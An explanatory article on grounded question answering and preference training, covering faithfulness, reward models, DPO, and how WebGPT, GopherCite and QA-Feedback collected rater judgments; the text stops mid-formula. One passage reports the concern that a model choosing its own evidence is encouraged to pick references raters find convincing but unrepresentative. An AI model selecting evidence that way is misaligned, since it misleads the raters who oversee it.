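# Document-Based Question Answering and Preference Optimisation: What People and Models Prefer in Grounded Answers

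## Questions, documents and preference pairs

In document-based question answering, a language model answers a question from a text that a user supplies or a search system retrieves, rather than from memory. Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a model on judgments of which of two answers to the same question is better. Developers combine the two when they want an assistant to answer from case law, manuals or web pages the way its users prefer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected such judgments for a model that searches the web. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) call these comparisons "document-based QA" in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*.

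### The task

The model receives a question and one or more documents and writes an answer, from one sentence to several paragraphs long. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule) from Google, is a typical example of the task with supplied documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each test case as a request, a document and an instruction to answer only from that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and run up to 32,000. One request asks only what a US appeals court concluded, while another asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for human window washers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, with the same prompts and newer models as judges.

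In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks the passages. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, point out that the user then has no control over the text the model gets. Some of it will be irrelevant, and sometimes all of it will be. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, reproduced this on purpose with questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each paired with ten passages. In half the cases, one passage held the answer and the other nine were distractors. In the rest, all ten were distractors, and the right response was to decline, that is, to say that the supplied text does not contain the answer.

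A grounded answer is one whose claims should be based on the supplied text. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text supports those claims, and a fully faithful answer has support for every one. Correctness is whether the claims are true in the world, regardless of the text. An answer that copies a mistake from its document can therefore be faithful but wrong. If the model instead adds a true fact from memory that the document doesn't support, the answer can be correct without being fully faithful.

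Benchmark designers disagree about whether an answer should follow the document when it conflicts with outside knowledge. Jacovi and colleagues want the model to follow the document and not bring in outside knowledge, even where the two conflict. By contrast, in one part of *RAG-RewardBench*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a model write counterfactual documents and counted the answer that kept to the true facts as better. Franzone and colleagues score grounding and correctness separately, because a legal answer can be fully supported by the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong conclusion.

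Completeness is how fully an answer covers the information in the text that is needed to answer the question. A cruder property, receptiveness, is whether the answer addresses the core question at all. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and gets the supported but useless reply that it "faced challenges in Q3".

Many systems also attach citations, which raises the question of whether each cited passage supports the sentence it accompanies. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations do not support its claims. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) also ask whether the model relied on the document it cites or only matched the document to an answer it already had. They estimated that up to 57% of citations lacked such reliance.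 They call this reliance "citation faithfulness", and it concerns how the model produced the answer, whereas faithfulness in the ordinary sense concerns only the answer and the text.

### One passage, three answers

Take an invented passage from the terms of a railway company:

> Travellers can claim a refund on a standard ticket until one hour before departure. They must send the claim through the account they used to buy the ticket. Bicycles need a separate ticket.

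The question is: "How do I get a refund on a standard ticket?" Three models answer.

- **Answer A:** "Send a claim through the account that bought the ticket, no later than one hour before departure. The money arrives within five working days."
- **Answer B:** "Send a claim through the account that bought the ticket."
- **Answer C:** "The document does not say how to get a refund."

Answer A gives everything the traveller needs but adds a sentence about payment that the passage does not support. Answer B keeps to the passage but leaves out the deadline. Answer C is a refusal, although the passage contains the answer.

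| Criterion | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | B, A; C disputed | The passage contains nothing about five working days |
| Completeness | A, B, C | Only A gives the deadline |
| Correctness | A and B level, or B ahead | It depends on how fast the company really pays |
| Receptiveness | A and B level, then C | C leaves the question unanswered |

Answer C is hard to classify under faithfulness. It makes no claim about refunds, so a checker that counts unsupported claims about refunds finds none, yet its single sentence describes the passage falsely. Xu and colleagues resolve this by treating declining as part of faithfulness, so that a model should decline when, and only when, the text lacks the answer.

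Reaching a single verdict from these criteria requires a rule for combining them. Xu and colleagues ask, "If a response is more relevant but less faithful, is it better?" Their rule checks the criteria in a fixed order. An unjustified refusal loses first, then the less faithful answer, then the less complete one, and conciseness breaks any remaining ties. This ranks the answers B, A, C. Franzone and colleagues use a similar order, but they add correctness between faithfulness and completeness and leave out conciseness. Under their labels, answer A is "partially supported", since its main conclusion stands and only a secondary claim fails. Answer B is "fully supported" but "incomplete", because it omits a condition. The comparison stops at faithfulness, where the two answers first differ, so B ranks above A despite the missing deadline.

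FACTS Grounding uses two pass-or-fail tests rather than ranking its criteria. A response must first address the request sufficiently. It must then contain no ungrounded claims, since a single one makes the whole response count as inaccurate. Answer A fails the second test, answer C fails the first, and answer B probably passes both.

All three rules favour answer B, but a traveller might reasonably prefer A. A traveller who follows B can miss the deadline and lose the fare, while one who follows A gets the refund and at worst waits longer than expected. The argument for putting faithfulness first is that nobody can tell in advance which invented sentence will be harmless. Xu and colleagues add that organisations name inaccuracy as their greatest worry about such systems. Putting faithfulness first is still a value judgement, and raters without such a rule can choose otherwise.

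Deleting the passage's second sentence, about the account, overturns the ranking, because the passage no longer explains how to claim. Answer C is now the right one, while A and B state a procedure that the passage doesn't support. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of change as a test. It pairs each question with a sufficient text and an insufficient one that differ only in the key information. A faithful model has to answer when given the sufficient text and decline when given the insufficient one.

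### From a preference to a training signal

A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label for the better one. In grounded question answering, the question comes with documents. The label may come from a rater (a person who compares or scores answers) or from a model judge (a language model or reward model that does the same). It may also come from a rule applied to separate labels. Franzone and colleagues had four models answer 100 questions under six retrieval conditions, which makes 3,600 possible comparisons. They used a rule to pick a strict winner in 1,220 of these and discarded the ties.

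To learn from such labels, a training method needs a link between the quality of an answer and the chance that it wins. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It gives every answer a number $r$, its reward, and assumes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

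The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Gaps add up, so if B scores one point above A, and A scores one point above C, then B should beat C about 88% of the time.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a question therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If an answer to a question about train tickets has a reward of 3 and an answer to a question about criminal law has a reward of 2, we can't tell from those rewards which answer is better.

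A single score also omits the reasons behind a choice. Suppose half the raters care most about faithfulness and pick B over A, while the other half care about completeness and pick A. The best-fitting gap between their scores is zero, the same as for two answers that nobody could tell apart.

**Reward models.** A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to produce the number $r$. In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues review, developers take a language model already tuned on good examples of the task, and add a final layer that outputs one score. They then minimise

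$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $x$ is the prompt (here the question with its documents), $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If it puts it one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

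**Reinforcement learning.** Developers can use a reward model to train the answering model. The answering model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from where it started. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, for which the reward scores are unreliable.

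**Best-of-n sampling.** A simpler way to use a reward model, which needs no further training, is to have the answering model write $n$ answers to the same question and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. This requires generating $n$ times as many answers. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 answers, and Jin and colleagues used 32. In the 2021 experiments with GPT-3, people preferred the best of 64 to the same model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against a reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage came from browsing, because a model with many attempts can visit many more pages and the reward model scores the answers after all the attempts are finished.

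**Direct preference optimisation.** Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning objective above has a known best solution, in which the trained model $\pi$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

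Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same question. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the DPO loss:

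$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs and $\theta$ is the weights being trained. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's gives a reward gap of only 0.14, or a predicted preference of about 53%. The trained model can also serve as a judge, because its probabilities imply a reward; Jin and colleagues call such models implicit reward models. The method was still in use in 2026, when Franzone and colleagues trained their legal reward models with it.

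### What the rater has to read

The same formulas also apply to jokes, advice and small talk, where no text settles which reply is better. When a factual question comes without a document, raters have to do research to check the answer. Nakano and colleagues made their model collect references so that raters could judge accuracy without doing that research themselves. Document-based question answering and summarisation are unusual because raters can check part of a response's quality against a text they already have. The rest, such as clarity or how much detail helps, remains a matter of judgment.

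Xu and colleagues observe that people must understand a long and perhaps specialised text before they can compare two answers to it, and Jin and colleagues used model judges for their labels partly because of this difficulty. A rater can confirm that a claim has support by finding one sentence, but has to read the whole document to establish that a claim has no support, that an answer omits a condition, or that a model was right to decline.

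Checking the answers against the passage takes a few seconds in the railway example, but several minutes with a document of 2,500 tokens. A rater who skips the check sees only that answer A is longer and more specific, and that it ends on a helpful detail. Nothing in the wording of A marks its last sentence as invented. A rater who has read the passage may also choose A, because it gives the deadline. Both raters then produce the same label, which has the same weight in the loss.

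## How human comparisons of grounded answers are collected

How researchers set up a comparison task determines what raters have to read and which criteria they apply, but the preference labels don't record these details. Three projects between 2021 and 2023 tried most of the possible setups, and researchers still use their results.

### WebGPT: a long inspection and one vote

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web with Bing before answering. Nakano and colleagues took 98% of the questions for their comparisons from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One was why people decided certain words were "bad". The other 2% were trivia questions, school science questions and requests to fact-check an answer.

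While browsing, the model could copy extracts from web pages. Each extract became a numbered reference with its page title and domain, and the model wrote its answer from these references. Because every answer came from its own search, the two answers in a pair usually had different references. Raters then followed seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
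2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
7. Compare the answers on overall usefulness.

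WebGPT's raters made comparisons on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For the last comparison, they used their own judgement but were given a rough order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant information. This is close to the fixed order that Xu and colleagues later applied, but WebGPT's raters could depart from it.

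For most of the project, raters had to complete all seven steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, they only had to give the overall rating. Training used only the overall rating, and treated "better" and "much better" as the same. Nakano and colleagues tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

The WebGPT project collected 21,548 comparisons of answers and released 19,578 of them. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the full set took roughly 3,600 hours. The project employed 56 contractors, most of them with a degree, and the five most active provided about half of the data. To monitor agreement, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 74% of the time, counting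 a tie against a non-tie as half an agreement.

### GopherCite: two boxes and a choice

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used much shorter evidence. Their model, DeepMind's GopherCite, gave a brief answer and one verbatim quote from a web page. Raters saw the answer in a blue box and the quote in a grey box under the page's title. They didn't see the page's address or the rest of its text, and they were not supposed to search for anything else.

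For each answer, the rater had two boxes to tick. "Plausible" meant the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply, as if in a conversation. "Supported" meant the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

An answer can pass either test without passing the other. One question asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the Castleford Tigers. The answer was marked plausible but not supported, presumably because the quote mentions neither the county nor the river. Another question asked whether Tor websites get free domains. The model replied that they use names ending in .onion, and supplied a quote confirming it. This answer was marked supported but not plausible, since it didn't address whether the domains are free.

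Raters then chose between the two answers. They had to choose an answer with both ticks over one without both. In all other cases they used their own judgement, and were advised to favour answers that were more helpful, more fluent or quicker to read. They could also call a tie, because both answers were good or both were bad, or say they were unsure. They had to justify their choice in at least seven words.

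Menick and colleagues collected these judgements in rounds. They trained the model on the ratings so far, had it write new answers, and sent those to the raters. After four rounds on short factual answers and two on longer explanations, they had 33,242 pairs for training the reward model.

The raters were crowd workers in the UK with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In the first screening, 100 of them rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. The 24 who matched the researchers at least 85% of the time on both boxes and on the overall choice joined a pool, which later grew to 113 people. All the training labels came from this pool.

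GopherCite's 85% threshold applies to raters' agreement with the researchers on a small test, not to their agreement with each other. If all 20 comparisons counted, a rater had to match the researchers on 17 of them for each judgement. Someone who agreed with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run would reach 17 on any one judgement about 23% of the time. Some raters in the pool therefore probably agreed with the researchers less often than the threshold suggests.

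### QA-Feedback: marking the errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark the errors in a single answer. This identifies the problem sentences, which a vote between two long answers doesn't do. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, uses ambiguous factual questions from an earlier dataset called ASQA. One example is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, which is ambiguous because the office changed hands that year. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages chosen to contain the relevant information, and all answers to it use the same passages.

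Workers looked for three kinds of error:

- **Irrelevant text**, which includes repetition and incoherence. Workers marked the words concerned, and the dataset records the error for each part of a sentence.
- **Unsupported facts**, meaning claims that the passages contradict or don't verify. Workers marked these too, and the dataset records them for each sentence.
- **Missing information**, which applies to the whole answer. Workers also marked the passage sentences that contained it, and said whether the answer lacked part of the actual answer, major background or minor background.

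Workers then rewrote the answer to fix every error. They checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, so an invented sentence that was also off-topic counted only as irrelevant. Irrelevant text made up 76% of the marked spans and unsupported facts made up 24%, but the 24% excludes unsupported text that was also irrelevant. Three quarters of the answers had missing information.

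Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and selected 15 workers. Marking one answer took about six minutes and paid $1.65 on average. Two workers marked each of 300 examples. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, 92% on whether a sentence had an unsupported fact, and 85% on whether an answer was complete.

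The same workers also compared four answers to a question by voting on all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. They agreed less on these votes than on the marking task, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the marking task's more concrete definitions.

Some of the agreement on marks would happen by chance. If two workers each labelled 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The observed 85% is 60% of the way from there to perfect agreement. About half of the sentence parts in the training data contained irrelevant text, so chance agreement on irrelevance is about 50%, and the observed 83% is two thirds of the way to perfect. Chance agreement is also about 50% for WebGPT's overall votes, and the observed 73% is a little under halfway to perfect. Marks still look more consistent than votes after this correction, although the two projects used different questions,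 answers and raters.

### How the design affects the labels

| | WebGPT | GopherCite | QA-Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the rater sees | Extracts that each model chose | One quote per answer | The same passages for every answer |
| Test for a claim | A reliable reference or common knowledge | The quote, unless the rater knows the answer is false | The passages |
| Result | One overall vote | Two ticks per answer and a vote | Marked errors, with separate votes |
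| Raters | 56 contractors | 113 screened crowd workers | 15 screened crowd workers |

When the two answers come from different documents, raters are judging the search as well as the writing. A WebGPT answer can win because the model found a better page, so the vote gives little information about how to write from a fixed document. The model also chooses the evidence that raters see. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence.

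Shared documents avoid the first problem and also let the rater see what an answer could have included but didn't. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports that SciArena, a collection of researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, also gave both models the same retrieved documents.

None of the three earlier projects deliberately paired questions with texts that lacked the answer. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to always answer, and it declined only when they replaced a low-scoring answer with "I don't know" afterwards. Their comparisons, like those in the other two datasets, therefore provide little evidence about when raters would want a model to decline.

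All three projects asked raters to check whether an answer was supported rather than whether it was true, but their definitions differ in ways that can change a label. For example, a passage may give an old refund deadline when the rater knows the new one. In QA-Feedback, an answer that repeats the old deadline has no factual error, because workers had to check facts strictly against the passages. In GopherCite, the same answer isn't supported, because raters could not mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false.

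Nakano and colleagues did use truth as the standard in one evaluation, which compared WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit. They removed the references, hired new contractors, gave them brief instructions and told them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. They considered the results less meaningful than those from the full procedure. Checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine, and brief instructions make it harder to know which criteria raters used.

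**Votes or separate criteria.** In an overall vote, the rater decides how much a missing deadline matters compared with an invented detail. Marking each criterion separately leaves that decision to whoever trains the model. A vote can also depend on things the researchers didn't intend to measure. For a comparison with Reddit answers, Menick and colleagues merged each answer and its quote into one text and dropped the "supported" box. They report that raters often chose answers by structure rather than content. One rater found it hard to choose between answers that gave nearly the same information in different words.

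A careful crowd worker can check whether a quote supports a claim, but may not know whether a technical answer omits an important finding. SciArena therefore used 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, used 31 PhD-level annotators. Expert labels are harder to get in large numbers, and Hou and colleagues could use only 169 comparisons from ResearchQA. Choosing crowd workers who agree with the researchers running a study makes the labels more consistent, but also shifts them towards those researchers' preferences.

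**Ties.** WebGPT's reward model treats a tie as a 50% chance for each answer. If $d$ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss on a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d).$$

This is smallest at $d = 0$, so a tie pulls the two rewards together. GopherCite's loss has the same effect. A tie between two well-supported answers can thus produce the same training signal as a tie between two invented ones, even though GopherCite's raters recorded which kind they meant. Menick and colleagues recover some of this distinction by also training the reward model to predict whether each answer has both ticks.

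Later researchers often remove ties. Oh and colleagues removed them from the WebGPT data, and Hou and colleagues removed ties and "both bad" votes from SciArena. This is reasonable for studying what drives a clear preference, but it makes raters seem to have clear preferences more often than they do.

Raters took about ten minutes per comparison in WebGPT. In QA-Feedback, they took about six minutes to read the passages and cast six votes on four answers, or about one minute per vote, which leaves little time to check every claim in every answer. GopherCite's quotes give raters less to read, but the amount of reading is also one of the criteria for judging answers, so between two supported answers, the one with the longer quote can lose.

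### The railway answers under two schemes

In the railway example, answer A gives the refund deadline but invents a sentence about five working days. Answer B is faithful but omits the deadline. Suppose both come with a quote of the passage's first two sentences.

Under GopherCite's instructions, both answers are plausible, but only B counts as supported. The quote has to support the whole answer, and nothing in it supports the five working days in A. The rater must therefore choose B, even if they would rather have received A.

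In QA-Feedback, a worker would mark A's second sentence as unsupported and B as incomplete. Wu and colleagues convert the completeness marks into preference pairs in which the answer missing less information wins, so A would beat B, reversing the earlier label. The two labels are compatible because the QA-Feedback label concerns only completeness. But a developer who put both into one dataset without recording the criterion would train a reward model on opposite preferences for the same pair of answers.

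If the invented sentence is removed from A, A has no errors under QA-Feedback's scheme, while B is still incomplete. Under GopherCite's instructions, both answers are now plausible and supported, so the rater is no longer required to choose B and has to decide between A, which is more helpful, and B, which is quicker to read.

GopherCite's rule also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. The original A has one invented detail, while answer C is no use to the traveller because it wrongly claims that the document doesn't explain refunds. The rule treats them the same because neither has both ticks. The rater would probably choose A, but the rule doesn't require it.

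### Agreement between raters as a ceiling

Researchers often test a model judge by counting how often it picks the same answer as a human rater. Raters disagree with each other, so no judge can match all of their labels. A judge can still score higher than the agreement rate between raters, which was 73% for WebGPT, because it can predict the most popular choice every time, while individual raters sometimes choose differently.

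If there are no ties and a share $q$ of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A judge that always picks the more popular answer matches a random rater with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 73% between raters means that $q$ is about 0.84, so the best possible judge would match a random rater about 84% of the time.

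The disagreement might instead be concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose that all raters agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. The agreement rate is again 73%, since $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 0.73$. But now the best possible judge also scores only 73%, because nobody can predict a coin toss. In general, if the agreement rate is $a$, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

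For the WebGPT comparisons, the ceiling is therefore somewhere between 73% and 84%. A judge that scored 75% could be close to that ceiling or well below it, and finding out which would require several votes on each pair. A score above 73% would show only that the judge predicts a typical rater better than another rater does, not that it evaluates answers better than people do.

More votes per pair can also raise the ceiling. If $q$ is 0.84 for every pair, the majority of three raters picks the popular answer about 93% of the time. Extra votes don't help when raters are evenly split on a pair. Menick and colleagues used three raters from their pool for each evaluation example, and six when they opened the task to new raters.

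Better raters might reduce the disagreement too, but probably not by much in WebGPT's case. Contractors agreed only slightly more often with the researchers, who had written the instructions, than with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the comparisons rather than from careless work.

All of these figures measure consistency between raters, not accuracy. If most raters miss the invented sentence in answer A and choose it for the deadline, their agreement is high, and a judge that catches the invention scores lower for disagreeing with them. Nakano and colleagues suspected that WebGPT invented fewer claims than GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly, because their raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

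## How to measure which factors drive a preference

Preference labels don't record why an answer was chosen, so researchers measure properties of both answers, such as length or the share of unsupported claims, and check which are associated with being preferred. They can repeat this for a model judge's choices and compare the results with those for people. PROFILE analyses each property separately, while mixed-effects regression estimates the effects of several properties together.

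### PROFILE's ten factors

Kim and colleagues (2025) published the final version of PROFILE in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*. A factor is a property of an answer that might affect whether someone prefers it. For document-based question answering, they used the WebGPT comparisons and scored ten factors.

| Factor | What PROFILE measures | Tool | Reported check |
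|---|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness | Whether the answer addresses the core question, yes or no | GPT-4o | 90% accuracy on 50 WebGPT examples |
| Length | Number of words | Word count | None |
| Number of facts | Number of atomic facts | GPT-4o | "Acceptable", with no figure |
| Helpfulness | Share of facts that help but aren't strictly needed | GPT-4o | 87% accuracy per answer, 80% per fact |
| Misinformation | Share of facts that may be incorrect or misleading | GPT-4o | 87% accuracy per answer, 70% precision per fact |
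| Off-focus | Share of facts unrelated to the main focus | GPT-4o | 83% accuracy, from an earlier test of GPT-4 |
| Hallucination | Share of facts that the source contradicts or doesn't mention | GPT-4o | 89% accuracy, from the same earlier test |
| Novel words | Share of words that don't appear in the source | Word matching | None |
| Fluency | Quality of the individual sentences | UniEval | None |
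| Coherence | Whether the sentences form a coherent whole | UniEval | None |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that make sense by themselves and can't be split further. It then answers a yes-or-no question about each fact, and the shares in the table come from these responses. UniEval is a trained model that scores a text from 0 to 1 on qualities such as fluency.

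In the railway example, answer A has 24 words and three atomic facts: where to send the claim, the deadline, and when the money arrives. The passage supports the first two, so one third of A's facts are hallucinated. Answer B has 10 words, one fact and no hallucination.

The checks on GPT-4o are fairly limited. The figures for hallucination and off-focus come from a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues, who tested the older GPT-4. The 70% precision for misinformation means that three in ten of the facts GPT-4o flagged were not misleading, but it does not measure how many misleading facts GPT-4o missed. Many of the false alarms were exaggerations, such as "Your paper is now 100% more skimmable".

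Misinformation is also a poor measure of correctness. GPT-4o receives the statement without the question or the document, and its instructions list medical, legal and financial advice as potentially misleading. An accurate statement of the criminal law could therefore count as misinformation.

None of the ten factors measures completeness. PROFILE has a source coverage factor, the share of the source's facts that appear in the output, but Oh and colleagues use it only for summaries. They also have no factor for declining to answer.

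### What counts as the source

Whether the hallucination factor is the opposite of faithfulness depends on which text GPT-4o compares the answer with. Oh and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to check whether each statement matches "the post", because they also used the prompt for summaries of Reddit posts. They don't specify which text replaces the post in question answering.

Their definition of hallucination mentions "the original source", which suggests that it means the references that came with each WebGPT answer. However, the helpfulness prompt puts the post in a slot labelled "question", so the post might be the question itself. In the 2024 preprint, Oh and colleagues classify hallucination as a comparison between source and output, but they describe question answering as focusing on other kinds of factor.

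The hallucination factor measures faithfulness to the extracts that WebGPT chose only if GPT-4o saw those references. If it saw only the question, "How do I get a refund on a standard ticket?", every fact in answers A and B would count as hallucinated, because the question mentions neither an account nor a deadline, and the two answers would tie at 100%. The novel-words factor is similarly unclear, because the published definitions assign it only to summarisation but the question-answering results include it. Both factors are therefore weak evidence about faithfulness.

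### The factor score

A factor score shows how consistently the preferred answer has more of a factor. A pair is concordant if the preferred answer has more of it, and discordant if the preferred answer has less. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $T$ ties, the score is

$$\tau(f) = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}.$$

If the longer answer wins in 55 pairs, loses in 35 and ties in 10, the score for length is $(55 - 35)/100 = 0.20$. The score ranges from -1, when the shorter answer always wins, to 1, when the longer one always does.

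The formula does not account for the size of a difference. Answer A is 14 words longer than answer B, but the pair would count the same if A were 200 words longer. The formula also does not account for the rater's reasons. If a rater picks A because it includes the deadline, the pair is concordant for length and number of facts, and also for hallucination because A contains the invented sentence. The pair is a tie for receptiveness because both answers address the question.

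PROFILE measures a model's preferences in two settings. In the evaluation setting, the model judges two existing answers and can call a tie. In the generation setting, the model writes five answers to one question, with target quality scores from 1 to 5. For any two of these answers, PROFILE treats the one with the higher target score as the one the model prefers.

The meaning of $T$ changes between these settings. In generation, the target scores always differ, so Oh and colleagues count a tie when two answers have the same amount of the factor. In evaluation, they remove those pairs and instead count a tie when the judge has no preference.

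If the ten ties in the length example are answers of equal length, the score is 0.20 under the generation rule and $20/90 = 0.22$ under the evaluation rule. The gap can be much larger for a yes-or-no factor such as receptiveness. Suppose that in 70 of 100 pairs both answers address the question or neither does, and that the receptive answer wins 25 of the other 30. The score is then $20/100 = 0.20$ under the generation rule and $20/30 = 0.67$ under the evaluation rule. A model's scores in the two settings are therefore not strictly comparable, even though the formula is the same.

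This may also affect the scores for human raters, since Oh and colleagues excluded pairs that people rated as ties. If they applied the evaluation rule to the rest, the human scores have no ties in the denominator. A score of 0.20 would then mean that the answer with more of the factor won 60% of the pairs in which the two answers differed on it. A yes-or-no factor could rank first among people even if the two answers didn't differ on it in most pairs.

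**Extraction errors.** GPT-4o's labelling mistakes usually pull a factor's score towards zero. In the receptiveness example, suppose GPT-4o labels each answer correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of each other and of the rater's choice. Of the 30 pairs that really differ, it orders about 24 correctly, reverses fewer than one and calls the rest ties. It also finds a false difference in about 13 of the 70 tied pairs. The expected score under the evaluation rule therefore falls from 0.67 to about 0.43. Length avoids these errors because a program counts the words. The ranking can thus favour factors that are easy to measure.

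In the generation setting, a model writes five answers with target scores from 1 to 5, on the assumption that higher-scored answers are closer to what it would write without a target. Oh and colleagues tested this by comparing the scored answers with answers written without a target. These ordinary answers were most similar to those with a target of 5. For GPT-4o in document-based question answering, similarity across the factors rose from 0.53 for a target of 1 to 0.70 for a target of 5. This supports the assumption, but a single prompt asks for all five answers in ascending order of score. The model has to make the answers differ and improve in order, so the scores may exaggerate how strongly it favours a property in normal use.

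### Comparing two rankings of factors

PROFILE ranks the factors by score for each agent, meaning the human raters or a model. Factor-level alignment is the correlation between two such rankings, and Oh and colleagues mainly report Kendall's tau. Ten factors make 45 pairs of factors. If no scores are equal, then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{45}.$$

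Reversing one pair changes tau by $2/45$, or about 0.044. A tau of 0.60 means that the two agents order 36 pairs of factors the same way and 9 the opposite way. This can happen if they disagree about many neighbouring factors, or if they order all the factors the same way except for one that one agent ranks first and the other ranks last.

With only ten factors, tau for two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so values between -0.49 and 0.49 can easily arise by chance. Small errors in the scores can also change tau. Four of the human scores for document-based question answering lie between 0.067 and 0.092, and reversing their order would change tau by up to 0.27. Oh and colleagues give no error margins. With 1,000 pairs of answers, the standard error of a factor score near zero would be about 0.03, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of those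 four scores, although errors on the same pairs partly cancel when factors are compared.

The ranking also uses signed scores, so a factor that raters strongly dislike comes last, below factors they ignore. Hallucination is last in the human ranking because raters dislike it most, but its score of -0.139 is the second largest in absolute value.

Factor-level alignment can supplement the agreement rate but not replace it, because two agents can be highly aligned on factors and still choose different answers. If two judges each independently pick the longer answer 60% of the time, their factor scores for length are equal, but they agree on only 52% of pairs.

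### Mixed-effects logistic regression

Hou and colleagues used regression to test whether citations affect the choice between answers to scientific questions, controlling for other differences such as length. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA.

For each pair, they calculate how much more of each property answer A has than answer B. They then standardise these differences, so that one unit is one standard deviation. If A has three more citations than B, the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is six, the standardised difference is 0.5. The model for the probability $p$ that A wins is

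$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \dots + \beta_k d_k + u.$$

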